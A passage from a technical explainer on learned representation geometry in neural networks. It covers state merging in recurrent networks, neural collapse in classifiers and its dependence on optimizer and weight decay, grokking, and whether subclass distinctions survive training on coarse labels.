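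Many pairs that could have merged stayed separate. The final automaton had far more than two states, though a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. An automaton only has to be finite, not minimal, to work on strings of any length. If the training set contains every string up to a length equal to the number of states the task requires, a finite automaton that is correct on the training data is correct on all strings.

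### The condition for merging

The two-point theory carries over with small changes. Two histories now share $N$ possible continuations in the training data, and each continuation has its own target. If $G<1$ is the average factor by which the recurrent step shrinks distances at the start of training, a pair merges when its targets agree for every continuation and

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the shorter history, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The right-hand side increases with more data, longer histories and, when $m$ exceeds $n$, smaller initial weights. If $G$ is 0.1, adding one symbol to the shorter history makes the right-hand side ten times larger for a given $N$. Consistent with this, van Rossem and Saxe found mergers only among histories above a certain length.

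The inequality also implies a threshold in the training conditions. In experiments that varied the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Otherwise, the network kept its tree of memorized strings.

The condition does not explain why the tree appears, since in the basic theory two histories with the same future never move apart. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that representations drift at different speeds. The recurrent weights act once per symbol, so gradient descent moves the representation of a long string faster than that of a short one. In a version of the model that allows this drift, agreeing pairs first separate and then merge. In the trained network, temporary separation was indeed more common when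 the two strings differed more in length. The later fall in the number of states came entirely from agreeing pairs that had separated and merged again.

The network's number of states falls just when it learns to generalize, so by that measure it becomes coarser. The tree distinguishes far more histories than the final automaton, but the extra distinctions don't help with the task, and the network still performs at chance on long strings. The automaton keeps the distinction that the task requires, between odd and even. A fall in the number of distinct representations can therefore mean that the network has learned to ignore irrelevant differences, and a rise can mean that it is memorizing.

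Van Rossem and Saxe found the same pattern with another activation function and on randomly generated tasks that need up to seven states. The pattern held only partly in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the attention patterns first split and then merged, but the hidden representations showed no clear merging. This evidence is also weaker because the count depended heavily on the threshold. Throughout training, a much larger threshold would have given a single state, and a much smaller one would have given as many states as inputs.

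### The activation function matters too

In the two-point theory, the activation function can affect the outcome only through the learning rates and the initial distances. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared ReLU with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and found a larger effect.

In the simplest task studied by Alleman and colleagues, the inputs formed four clusters at random positions, and a network with one hidden layer had to give two of the clusters one label and the other two another. Tanh and ReLU networks both learned this, but the hidden representation came to mirror the labels in tanh networks, while in ReLU networks it retained much of the arrangement of the inputs. They also tested whether a linear readout could recover groupings of the clusters other than the one the labels defined. The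 readout was accurate in both kinds of network, but over training its accuracy rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks.

The cause lies in how each hidden neuron learns. The change in a neuron's input weights $v$ is

$$\Delta v = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(v\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error on input $i$, multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. A neuron that happens to respond to one cluster therefore learns from that cluster and ignores the others, which strengthens its initial preference. Different neurons specialize in different clusters, and the differences within a class survive. For tanh the slope is close to zero wherever the neuron already responds strongly, whether positively or negatively. Most of the learning then comes from inputs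 to which it responds weakly, and this evens out its responses within each class.

Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation with a clipped ReLU that levels off at 1. It is as asymmetric around zero as an ordinary ReLU but flat at both ends like tanh. Networks that used it behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect, so the flattening at both ends matters most.

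The task also affects the result. When the clusters were arranged as in XOR, neither kind of network could mirror the labels in its single hidden layer. As Alleman and colleagues moved the clusters towards an arrangement that a straight boundary could divide, tanh networks switched to a label-like representation after a small change, whereas ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept clear traces of the inputs. With more noise in the training inputs, tanh networks shifted back rather abruptly towards preserving the input arrangement.

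This dependence on the activation function seems to conflict with van Rossem and Saxe's finding that one set of equations fits both tanh and ReLU networks. This may be partly because Alleman and colleagues mostly used networks with a single hidden layer, and the two-point theory had already failed for a shallow network on XOR. But Alleman and colleagues saw the same tendency, to varying degrees, in networks with five and ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, including ResNet-18. Targets and initial weights give a good first prediction of which inputs merge, but two networks that learn the same labels equally well can still differ in how much they preserve the differences between inputs of the same class.

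## Neural collapse: how classifiers gather each class to a point

In a classifier, every photograph of a cat has the same target. According to the two-point theory in the previous section, inputs with the same target tend to merge when the initial weights are small. Similarly, late in the training of large image classifiers, the representations of each class contract towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named this pattern neural collapse.

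Neural collapse develops in the "terminal phase" of training, which begins when the network classifies all its training images correctly. The weights continue to change in this phase because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is still above zero. It reaches zero only if the network assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class of every image.

### The four properties

Let $h$ be the representation in the last layer before the output, $\mu_c$ its mean over the training images of class $c$, $\mu_G$ its mean over all training images, and $K$ the number of classes. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their class means, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around $\mu_G$.

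Papyan and colleagues measure the contraction of the classes with a scatter ratio, which researchers usually call NC1:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big) \to 0.$$

The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which here acts as an inverse along the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all other directions.

The second property (NC2) is the even arrangement of the class means. Seen from $\mu_G$, they become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle:

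$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The value follows from the centering. If $K$ vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair is separated by the same angle $\theta$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)\cos\theta = 0$, so $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$. Two classes lie in opposite directions, three form angles of 120°, and ten have a cosine of about −0.11, or an angle of 96°. With a thousand classes the angles are almost exactly 90°. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

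The other two properties concern the final linear classifier, which has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class. Its weight vectors become proportional to the centered class means (NC3), and its decisions come to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean (NC4):

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert.$$

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the others if the classifier is optimal for the given representations. For example, the optimal classifier for a squared-error loss multiplies the class means by the inverse of the total covariance. When the classes have shrunk to points and the means are evenly spread, that covariance is the same in every direction along which the means differ, so multiplying by its inverse only rescales the means.

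### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and no data augmentation. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and, for each combination of network type and dataset, analyzed the one with the best final test error.

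All 21 combinations showed the same trends. The class means became more equal in length, the cosines between them approached $-1/(K-1)$, the classifier's weights approached the means, and the scatter ratio fell. Much of this happened after the training error had reached approximately zero. On test images, the network's predictions increasingly matched those of the nearest-mean rule.

Test accuracy also rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the average gain across all 21 was half a percentage point. It fell in the other three, including two of the three ImageNet networks. DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38% on ImageNet. The improvements are weak evidence that collapse helps generalization, because the learning rate was also reduced on a schedule, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

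The contraction is also much less complete for images the network hasn't seen. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the findings on training data but found that the representations of test images did not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

### Finer between classes, coarser within them

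Collapse makes a representation finer by one measure and coarser by another. Suppose that ten class means are evenly spaced, each at a distance of 1 from the center, and that each class's images scatter around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Any two means are then 1.49 apart, and a linear readout distinguishing two of the classes misclassifies about 7% of their images. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the error rate drops below one in a trillion.

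At that point the scatter ratio is still about 0.08. Further contraction barely affects how well a readout can separate the training classes, but it continues to shrink the differences between images of the same class. The next section covers whether subclasses within a collapsed class remain distinguishable.

The number of classes, $K$, determines how many dimensions the representation uses once collapse is complete. When each class has shrunk to a point and the points are evenly spread, all the variance is split equally among $K-1$ directions, so the effective rank is exactly $K-1$. With ten classes it is 9, whether the layer has 50 dimensions or 5,000.

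Networks that predict continuous quantities show a related pattern, although they have no classes. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained such networks to estimate people's ages from photographs, steer a simulated car and imitate the movements of simulated robots. In the last several layers, nearly all the variance in the representations lay in as many directions as the target had dimensions, and inputs were arranged in those directions much like their targets. Faces of different ages therefore stay apart, while differences unrelated to age shrink.

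Rangamani and Unal also used a dataset with four nearly identical targets, the running times of the same computation measured four times. They tested whether collapsed networks use all the target dimensions or only those in which the targets vary substantially, and report that the networks learn the smaller number of dimensions.

### Why the loss and weight decay favor this geometry

The standard explanation uses the *unconstrained features model*. It leaves out every layer before the classifier and treats each training example's representation $h_i$ as a free vector, which optimization can place anywhere:

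$$\min_{W,\,h_1,\dots,h_N}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(Wh_i,\,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay, which in this model also applies to the representations.

For any fixed classifier $W$, finding the best feature vector $h_i$ is the same minimization problem for all examples with the same label. The penalty on $\lVert h_i\rVert^2$ ensures that this problem has only one solution, so all of these examples end up at the same vector.

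The class means spread out evenly because the penalty limits how long the vectors can be. Without a penalty, the network could keep lowering the cross-entropy by making all its vectors longer. The penalty grows with length, so the best arrangement is the one that gives the largest differences between scores for a given length. Centered vectors of equal length cannot have an average pairwise cosine below $-1/(K-1)$. An uneven arrangement would place some pairs of classes closer together than this and others further apart, and the close pairs would raise the loss more than the distant pairs would lower it. The classifier's weights align with the means for a similar reason, because the product $w_c\cdot h$ is largest, for given lengths, when the two vectors point the same way.

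According to a summary by Alqithami (2026) in *CÆNL*, Zhu and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy, every global minimum of the model has the collapsed geometry and every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle. Gradient descent therefore has no bad local minimum to get stuck in.

The model contains labels but no inputs. It predicts the same geometry for sharp photographs, blurred photographs and photographs with randomly shuffled labels, so it cannot explain why a collapsed network would generalize. Alqithami also describes Hong and Ling's analysis of shallow networks, which includes the inputs. In that analysis, networks can collapse and still generalize poorly if the inputs carry only a weak signal about the class.

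A real network also has to produce the representations with its weights, which may change the best solution. Súkeník and colleagues studied a version of the model with several layers and found cases in which solutions of lower rank are better than the collapsed one. They later analyzed complete networks with the usual input data. They proved that in certain regularized ResNets and transformers with layer normalization (which rescales each vector to a standard size), the globally optimal weights produce approximately collapsed representations, and the approximation improves with depth. The proof does not guarantee that training finds these weights.

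### When collapse sets in

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that networks collapse when their representations have a characteristic length. The networks trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then with a squared-error loss. Rupa counted a network as collapsed when the scatter ratio, here the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance, fell below 0.01. The cutoff was 0.05 for some networks that could not reach 0.01.

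In a five-layer network trained on MNIST, the average length of the last-layer vectors fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at epoch 310, when the network met the criterion for collapse. A tenfold change in weight decay moved the onset between epochs 290 and 380, and making the layers eight times wider moved it from epoch 383 to 257. The length at onset hardly changed in either case, but it depended on the combination of network and dataset. A ResNet-20 collapsed at a length of 5.87 on MNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10.

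An intervention by Rupa suggests that the shortening of the network's vectors does not trigger the collapse. At the switch to squared error, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or by 3, which changed the average vector length from about 16 to 5 or 49. In both conditions, and with the weights unscaled, the length fell to between 1.05 and 1.10 by the onset of collapse, and the time of onset did not differ significantly. The length therefore marks the collapsed state, but it is of little use as an early warning because it approaches its final value at about the same time as the scatter ratio.

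The unconstrained features model gives the right order of magnitude for the simplest network. With squared error and one-hot targets (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the length of each vector at the optimum is

$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)},$$

or about 0.95 for ten classes. Weight decay barely affects this value because $\lambda$ is tiny, so the size of the targets sets the length. The formula cannot account for the ResNet-20's value of 5.87, since neither the architecture nor the dataset appears in it.

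Even these small networks did not always collapse. With five times the default weight decay, the five-layer network's ratio stalled at about 0.03. In Rupa's only run with cross-entropy alone, the same network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly by epoch 20, but its ratio was 0.114 after 600 epochs.

### The choice of optimizer

The optimizer also affects the final geometry. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared six optimizers across almost 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. The important difference between them was how they apply weight decay. Adam uses *coupled* weight decay, which adds the penalty to the gradient before the optimizer processes it. AdamW uses *decoupled* weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly in a separate step.

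The table gives final values for a ResNet-9 trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with the change since the start of training in parentheses. Lower values mean stronger collapse. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimizer | Scatter within classes (NC1) | Deviation from the even arrangement (NC2) | Mismatch between classifier and means (NC3) |
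|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.35 (−75.1%) |
| SGDW | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.46 (−42.4%) | 0.80 (−43.5%) |
| Adam | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) |
| AdamW | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) |

To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues looked at the sum of the classifier's weight vectors. The centered class means add up to zero, so in a fully collapsed network the weight vectors must too. If their sum stays away from zero, the network cannot fully collapse.

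The cross-entropy gradient never changes this sum. If the network gives ten classes equal probabilities for an image, the errors are −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the other nine, which add up to zero. Under SGD, only weight decay changes the sum in the long run, shrinking it by a constant factor per step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum halves about every 14,000 steps. Coupled weight decay also passes through the momentum term, and a momentum of 0.9 makes it act about ten times faster. This may be why SGD collapsed further than SGDW in the same number of epochs.

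Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each component of the gradient by its typical size. In the extreme case, they keep only the signs, so the errors in the example become one −1 and nine +1s, which no longer cancel. For this case and a simplified model, Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum settles at a value above zero if the weight decay is decoupled. If it is coupled, the sum first grows and later shrinks to zero, provided the learning rate falls to zero.

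Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. This is accurate for the complete pattern, but AdamW still reduced the scatter within classes by 97%. The even arrangement and the match with the classifier were the main parts missing. The conclusion may also depend on the loss, since the errors of a squared-error loss don't cancel. Rupa trained a small vision transformer on MNIST with AdamW and a squared-error phase. Its scatter ratio fell to about 0.02, and its cosines deviated from the ideal value by only about 0.05 on average.

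### Grokking as a late collapse

If the classes contract long after the network has fitted its training data, the contraction might explain grokking. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, developed this idea. They start from the within-class variance of all possible inputs, including those the network has never seen. Let $v$ be this variance for one class, and let $m$ be the distance from the class's mean to the classifier's boundary with another class. The probability that an input from the first class falls on the wrong side is at most

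$$\frac{1}{1+m^2/v}.$$

If $m$ is 0.3 and $v$ is 0.01, the bound is 10%. If $v$ falls to 0.001 and the mean does not move, the bound is 1.1%. A network can therefore become more accurate on new inputs even if its class means and boundaries stay fixed.

Their second theorem gives upper bounds on two times for networks trained with squared error and weight decay, under several technical assumptions. The training loss becomes small within a time of order $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the within-class variance of the training data becomes small within a time of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.01, the second bound is about a hundred times longer, apart from constants and logarithms. The variance could shrink earlier than its bound, so the evidence for an actual delay comes from experiments.

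Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST with initial weights eight times their usual size, which keeps the early phase of training close to lazy. The network fitted its training images early but misclassified many test images, because their representations were widely scattered. Much later the scatter shrank, and test accuracy rose at the same time, reaching 88% after 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The network was trained with AdamW, so the shrinking scatter fits the finding that AdamW contracts classes. But the class means came closer to an even arrangement than the results of Zhao and colleagues would suggest. The two experiments differed in network, dataset and training length.

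In a further theorem, Sakamoto and Sato scale the representations so that the longest has length 1 and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. They show that the noisy representation then carries at most $v/2\sigma^2$ nats of information about an input beyond its class, where $v$ is now averaged over the classes and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $v = 0.02$, the limit is 1.44 bits. If $v$ falls tenfold, it is 0.14 bits, too little to tell the images of a class apart reliably. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the limit is a hundred times higher, so the outcome depends on the noise, as it did for the cat and dog breeds.

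The experiments show that contraction and generalization happen together, but weight decay also changes the network in other ways that could improve generalization. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) defend a different explanation in *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*, where flatness means that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

### Training runs without collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained for hundreds of epochs, but practitioners often start from a pretrained network and adapt it to a new task in far fewer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) examined four such cases, adapting ResNet-50 to two image datasets and BERT-Base, a language model, to two text datasets. The four datasets are standard tests of whether a classifier works for rare groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

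Hill and colleagues had expected collapse to explain why retraining only the last layer improves accuracy for these groups. But they found no clear sign of collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The scatter ratio fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. At the end of training, its values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

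Some of the scatter that Hill and colleagues measured may never have reached the classifier. Their ResNet-50 representations had 100,352 numbers each, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions. This suggests that they measured the representations before the network averages over positions. The sizes for BERT-Base suggest that they similarly included the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Still, the result is good evidence that a classifier can be accurate and in ordinary use without having collapsed.

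Whether a network counts as collapsed also depends on the formula and the cutoff. Papyan and colleagues and Hill and colleagues ignore scatter in directions where the class means do not differ, while Rupa includes it. In the earlier example with ten classes and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first formula gives 0.08, while Rupa's gives 5.1 in a layer with 512 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues treat SGD's final value of 0.05 as collapse, but Rupa's strict criterion requires a value one-fifth as large. Since all these ratios fall gradually, the values themselves are more informative than reports that collapse did or did not occur.

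### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary, but it has far more classes than dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. The even arrangement of $K$ class means requires at least $K-1$ dimensions, so these models cannot reach it.

Alcala and colleagues, whose work Alqithami summarizes, described the alternatives when there are slightly too many classes, from $d+2$ to $2d$ in $d$ dimensions. In that range, every pair of class means can still be at least 90° apart. With more than $2d$ classes, some pairs must be less than 90° apart, and language models usually have many times that number of classes.

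Another obstacle to the contraction of each class is that the same text can have several continuations. If one training document continues "a cup of" with "tea" and another with "coffee", and all the preceding text is identical, the model produces the same vector both times. The classes "tea" and "coffee" then share a point, so they cannot both shrink to single points without merging. The training error also never reaches zero on such data, so the terminal phase, as Papyan and colleagues define it, never begins. Rangamani and Unal note that Wu and Papyan have defined versions of the collapse properties for large language models.

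The reasoning behind the unconstrained features model still applies in a modified form. If two contexts have the same next-token probabilities, the minimization problem is the same for both, so their optimal last-layer vectors are identical. If the probabilities differ, the optimal vectors generally differ too, even when the most likely next token is the same.

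## What happens to distinctions the labels do not ask for

The unconstrained features model predicts that all training images with the same label end up at the same vector, whatever they show. If cats and ships share a label, their last-layer representations should become identical. Researchers can test this by training a network on coarse labels and then looking for the finer classes in its representations.

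### Five labels, ten clusters

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it classified every training image correctly. The network collapsed by the usual measures. Its scatter ratio fell towards zero, and the five class means spread out evenly.

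They also measured how far apart the original classes were in the last layer. For every two classes, and for each class with itself, they averaged the squared distances between the vectors of all pairs of images, one from each class. Distances within each original class shrank first, and at the end of training they were still clearly smaller than distances between the two classes that shared a label. A complete collapse would have made these distances equal, so that a dog was as close to an airplane as to another dog. The labels therefore affected the representation later than the structure of the images did, and never fully erased that structure.

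To test whether the remaining difference was usable, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They projected the vectors of each coarse class onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. They then trained a linear probe on the full representations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. On test images, the probe identified the original classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Because clustering does not reveal which group corresponds to which class, they tried every matching and reported the best. This could not have inflated the result much, since a classifier that identified the coarse class correctly but guessed between its two original classes would score only about 50%.

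A low scatter ratio is compatible with this result because the ratio ignores some of the scatter. Five class means differ along at most four directions, and this layer has 512 dimensions, so dogs and airplanes could be far apart along the other 508 without affecting the ratio. The distances show that the gap between them was small compared with the gaps between coarse classes, but, as with the cat and dog breeds, a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise.

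The two parts of each cluster were still visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some left more of this structure than others. A DenseNet-121 gave similar results, but a VGG network merged the two classes of each pair from early in training, and nobody has explained why. Whether the original classes stay distinct therefore depends on the network as well as on the images and labels.

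### Similar classes and random halves

To see what happens to classes that look alike, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which combines five related classes. The network separated only some of the classes that shared a label. In one superclass of vehicles, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, it mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues instead grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group were much better separated.

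They also ran the opposite experiment, with labels finer than the natural classes. They split each CIFAR-10 class into two random halves and trained on the resulting 20 labels. Nothing in an image predicts which half it belongs to, so the network has to memorize the assignment. Early in training the representations formed ten clusters, one for each natural class. Later they separated into 20, although the two halves of each class remained closer to each other than to other classes. The representation became finer as measured by the number of clusters, but the extra distinctions were useless for new images, like the tree of memorized strings in the parity experiment.

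### Information that rises and then falls

Kleinman and colleagues measured how much usable information a network held, over the course of training, about distinctions the labels did not require. They define usable information as the initial uncertainty about a label minus a decoder's test loss. They trained a ResNet-18 to output whether the class of a CIFAR-10 image has an even or odd number in the dataset's list. The even group contains airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, so the division is arbitrary.

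The coarse label carries 1 bit of information, and the original class carries 3.32 bits. A representation that contains only the coarse label still gives 1 bit about the class, because it rules out five of the ten classes. If a decoder finds more than 1 bit about the class, the representation contains distinctions that the task did not require.

At first the usable information about both labels rose, although the network never received the original ones. Around epoch 100, the information about the original classes fell to the level implied by the coarse label alone. This happened with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images. Lower learning rates changed the outcome:

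| Initial learning rate | Usable information about the original classes | Validation accuracy on even/odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | rose, then fell | 96% |
| 0.075 | rose, then fell | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | rose, then fell | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | rose and stayed | 95.8% |
| 0.001 | rose and stayed | 92% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the information also fell with batches of 64 images, but not with batches of 256, 512 or 1,024.

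Kleinman and colleagues attribute the fall to the implicit regularization of stochastic gradient descent, which they associate with large learning rates and small batches. Weight decay could also contribute, because its effect per step is proportional to the learning rate. With their settings, including momentum, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to about 0.15% of its initial value when the learning rate starts at 0.1, but only to about 52% when it starts at 0.01. Neither explanation seems complete. Halving the learning rate and doubling the batch size each halve the ratio of learning rate to batch size (a common estimate of the noise in training) and the total weight decay per epoch, yet the information fell with the halved learning rate and not with the doubled batch size.

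The fall was also incomplete or not visible in two other experiments. In a second type of network, the All-CNN, the information decreased but did not quite reach the minimum. A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 ended close to the minimum, at about 3.5 bits, without a visible rise and fall. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that this is because the superclasses already reflect most of what the network would learn about the individual classes, or because 500 images per class are too few.

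Earlier training can also affect whether a network keeps a distinction that the final labels leave out, and it can help or hurt performance on the final task. Kleinman and colleagues trained small networks to output the direction of the target whose color matched the main color of a checkerboard. When training started from random weights, the last layer ended with almost no usable information about the color, although the network needed the color to find the direction. When they first trained the network for 20 epochs to report the color, some of that information remained at the end. Longer pretraining left more of it and made the network generalize worse. On CIFAR-100, however, 20 epochs of pretraining on the 100 original classes raised the final accuracy on superclasses from 83.5% to 85.6%.

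### Can both results be right?

Yang and colleagues recovered the original classes of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly at the end of training, while Kleinman and colleagues found no additional information about them. Both studies examined the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. But one merged pairs of classes and the other merged groups of five, and larger groups may contract differently.

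The readouts differed as well. Kleinman and colleagues trained a decoder with two hidden layers on 7,500 samples for 50 epochs, with strong dropout and weight decay. Such a decoder may fail to amplify a very small but clean difference between two clusters, and would then give a similar result to one for a representation with no difference. The clustering method examined each coarse class separately, so the large distances between coarse classes could not hide the small ones within them. Neither group applied the other's test to its own networks, so it isn't clear whether the information in Kleinman and colleagues' experiment disappeared or only became harder to read out. Their measure defines information by what a particular decoder can extract, so it supports the second description in either case.

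### A theory in which subclass features stay weak

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analyze a model in which training on superclass labels should leave a network almost unable to distinguish subclasses. There are two superclasses, each with $k$ subclasses. An image consists of many patches, each with $d$ numbers. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole superclass, about as many contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest contain noise. For cats, the common feature might be ear shape and the specific one the fur of a particular breed. All features have the same strength and are uncorrelated.

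The network applies one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to every patch. With random initial weights, a few neurons respond to each feature, and the total responses to common and specific features are about equal. During coarse training, the neurons for the common feature grow about $k$ times as fast as those for a given subclass's feature, because every image of the superclass contains the common feature and only one in $k$ contains the subclass's feature.

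Growth slows when the network classifies the training images confidently, since the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then close to zero. At that point the response to the common feature is of order $\log d$, and the response to a subclass feature satisfies

$$\text{subclass response} \le O\!\left(\frac{\log d}{k}\right).$$

If the common response is 10 and there are 100 subclasses, the subclass response is about 0.1, apart from constant factors. When the subclasses have separate labels, every image of a class contains both the common feature and the subclass feature, so the neurons for both grow at similar rates and the network learns both.

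The difference matters for hard images, in which noise replaces the common feature and some patches contain misleading patterns. The network misclassifies a substantial share of these images after any polynomial number of coarse training steps, but its error on them becomes small after fine-grained training. The theorem assumes that training uses only easy images, which contain both features. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also specifies that every training step uses new images, so memorization plays no part in the result.

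### Why theory and experiment can differ

Yang and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for a different model. Their data form four Gaussian clusters, two for each label, and they train a network with one hidden layer to predict only the label. After training, two inputs from the same cluster have much closer representations than two inputs from different clusters with the same label. This happens because each neuron becomes more strongly correlated with the cluster means than with the noise in individual inputs.

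The main difference is in the data. The four cluster means are at right angles to each other, so the two clusters of a label share no feature, and the network has to respond to each separately. In the model studied by Hong and colleagues, the feature common to a label's subclasses is enough to predict the label. Airplanes and dogs are more like the Gaussian clusters, since they have little in common that distinguishes them from the other pairs, while crabs and lobsters share much of their appearance. The CIFAR-100 results fit this account. The number of subclasses also matters, because the bound becomes small only when $k$ is large. By the same reasoning, with two subclasses per label, the subclass response would be only about half as strong as the common one.

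The two theorems also describe different periods of training. Hong and colleagues bound the subclass response throughout a long training run, whereas Yang and colleagues stop training while the activations are still small, and use a loss whose gradient never fades. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that subclasses can separate early, but not that they stay separate. The evidence that the separation lasts comes from their long image experiment. Their theorem also concerns extremely high-dimensional inputs. With their example parameters, the explicit conditions in the proof would require more than $10^{90}$ dimensions.

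Regularization can remove a difference after the network has learned it. In the unconstrained features model, the penalty on the length of the vectors makes images with the same label merge completely. Yang and colleagues' theorem has no such penalty. In their simulations with Gaussian clusters, weight decay did not affect the separation of subclasses, but the image experiments were more sensitive to the training settings. If the information really disappeared in the even/odd experiment, a similar process must have removed it, because an arbitrary group of five classes has no obvious common feature that would make other features unnecessary.

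A network can preserve a distinction even if it responds to it only weakly. The bound limits the size of the subclass response, but a new probe can amplify a small response if the noise is even smaller. Hong and colleagues' network fails on hard images because it uses its existing readout and those images contain much stronger noise than the training images. The theorem does not rule out recovering the subclasses from clean images with a new probe, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

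### Do finer labels give better representations?

For classification, the evidence mostly favors fine labels, within limits. Hong and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet21k with labels from different levels of its hierarchy, then adapted it to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k. Final accuracy rose as the pretraining labels became finer. With about 1,000 pretraining classes, the transformer was hardly more accurate than one trained on ImageNet1k alone, even though the pretraining set had about ten times as many images, as Hong and colleagues note in the earlier version of their paper.

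In a second experiment, the final task was to sort photographs of living things from the iNaturalist collection into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on finer biological categories reduced the error when there were fewer than about 1,000 categories, but the error rose again with even finer labels. Randomly assigned classes gave the worst results. More classes help only if they reflect visible differences that matter for the final task and each class has enough images.

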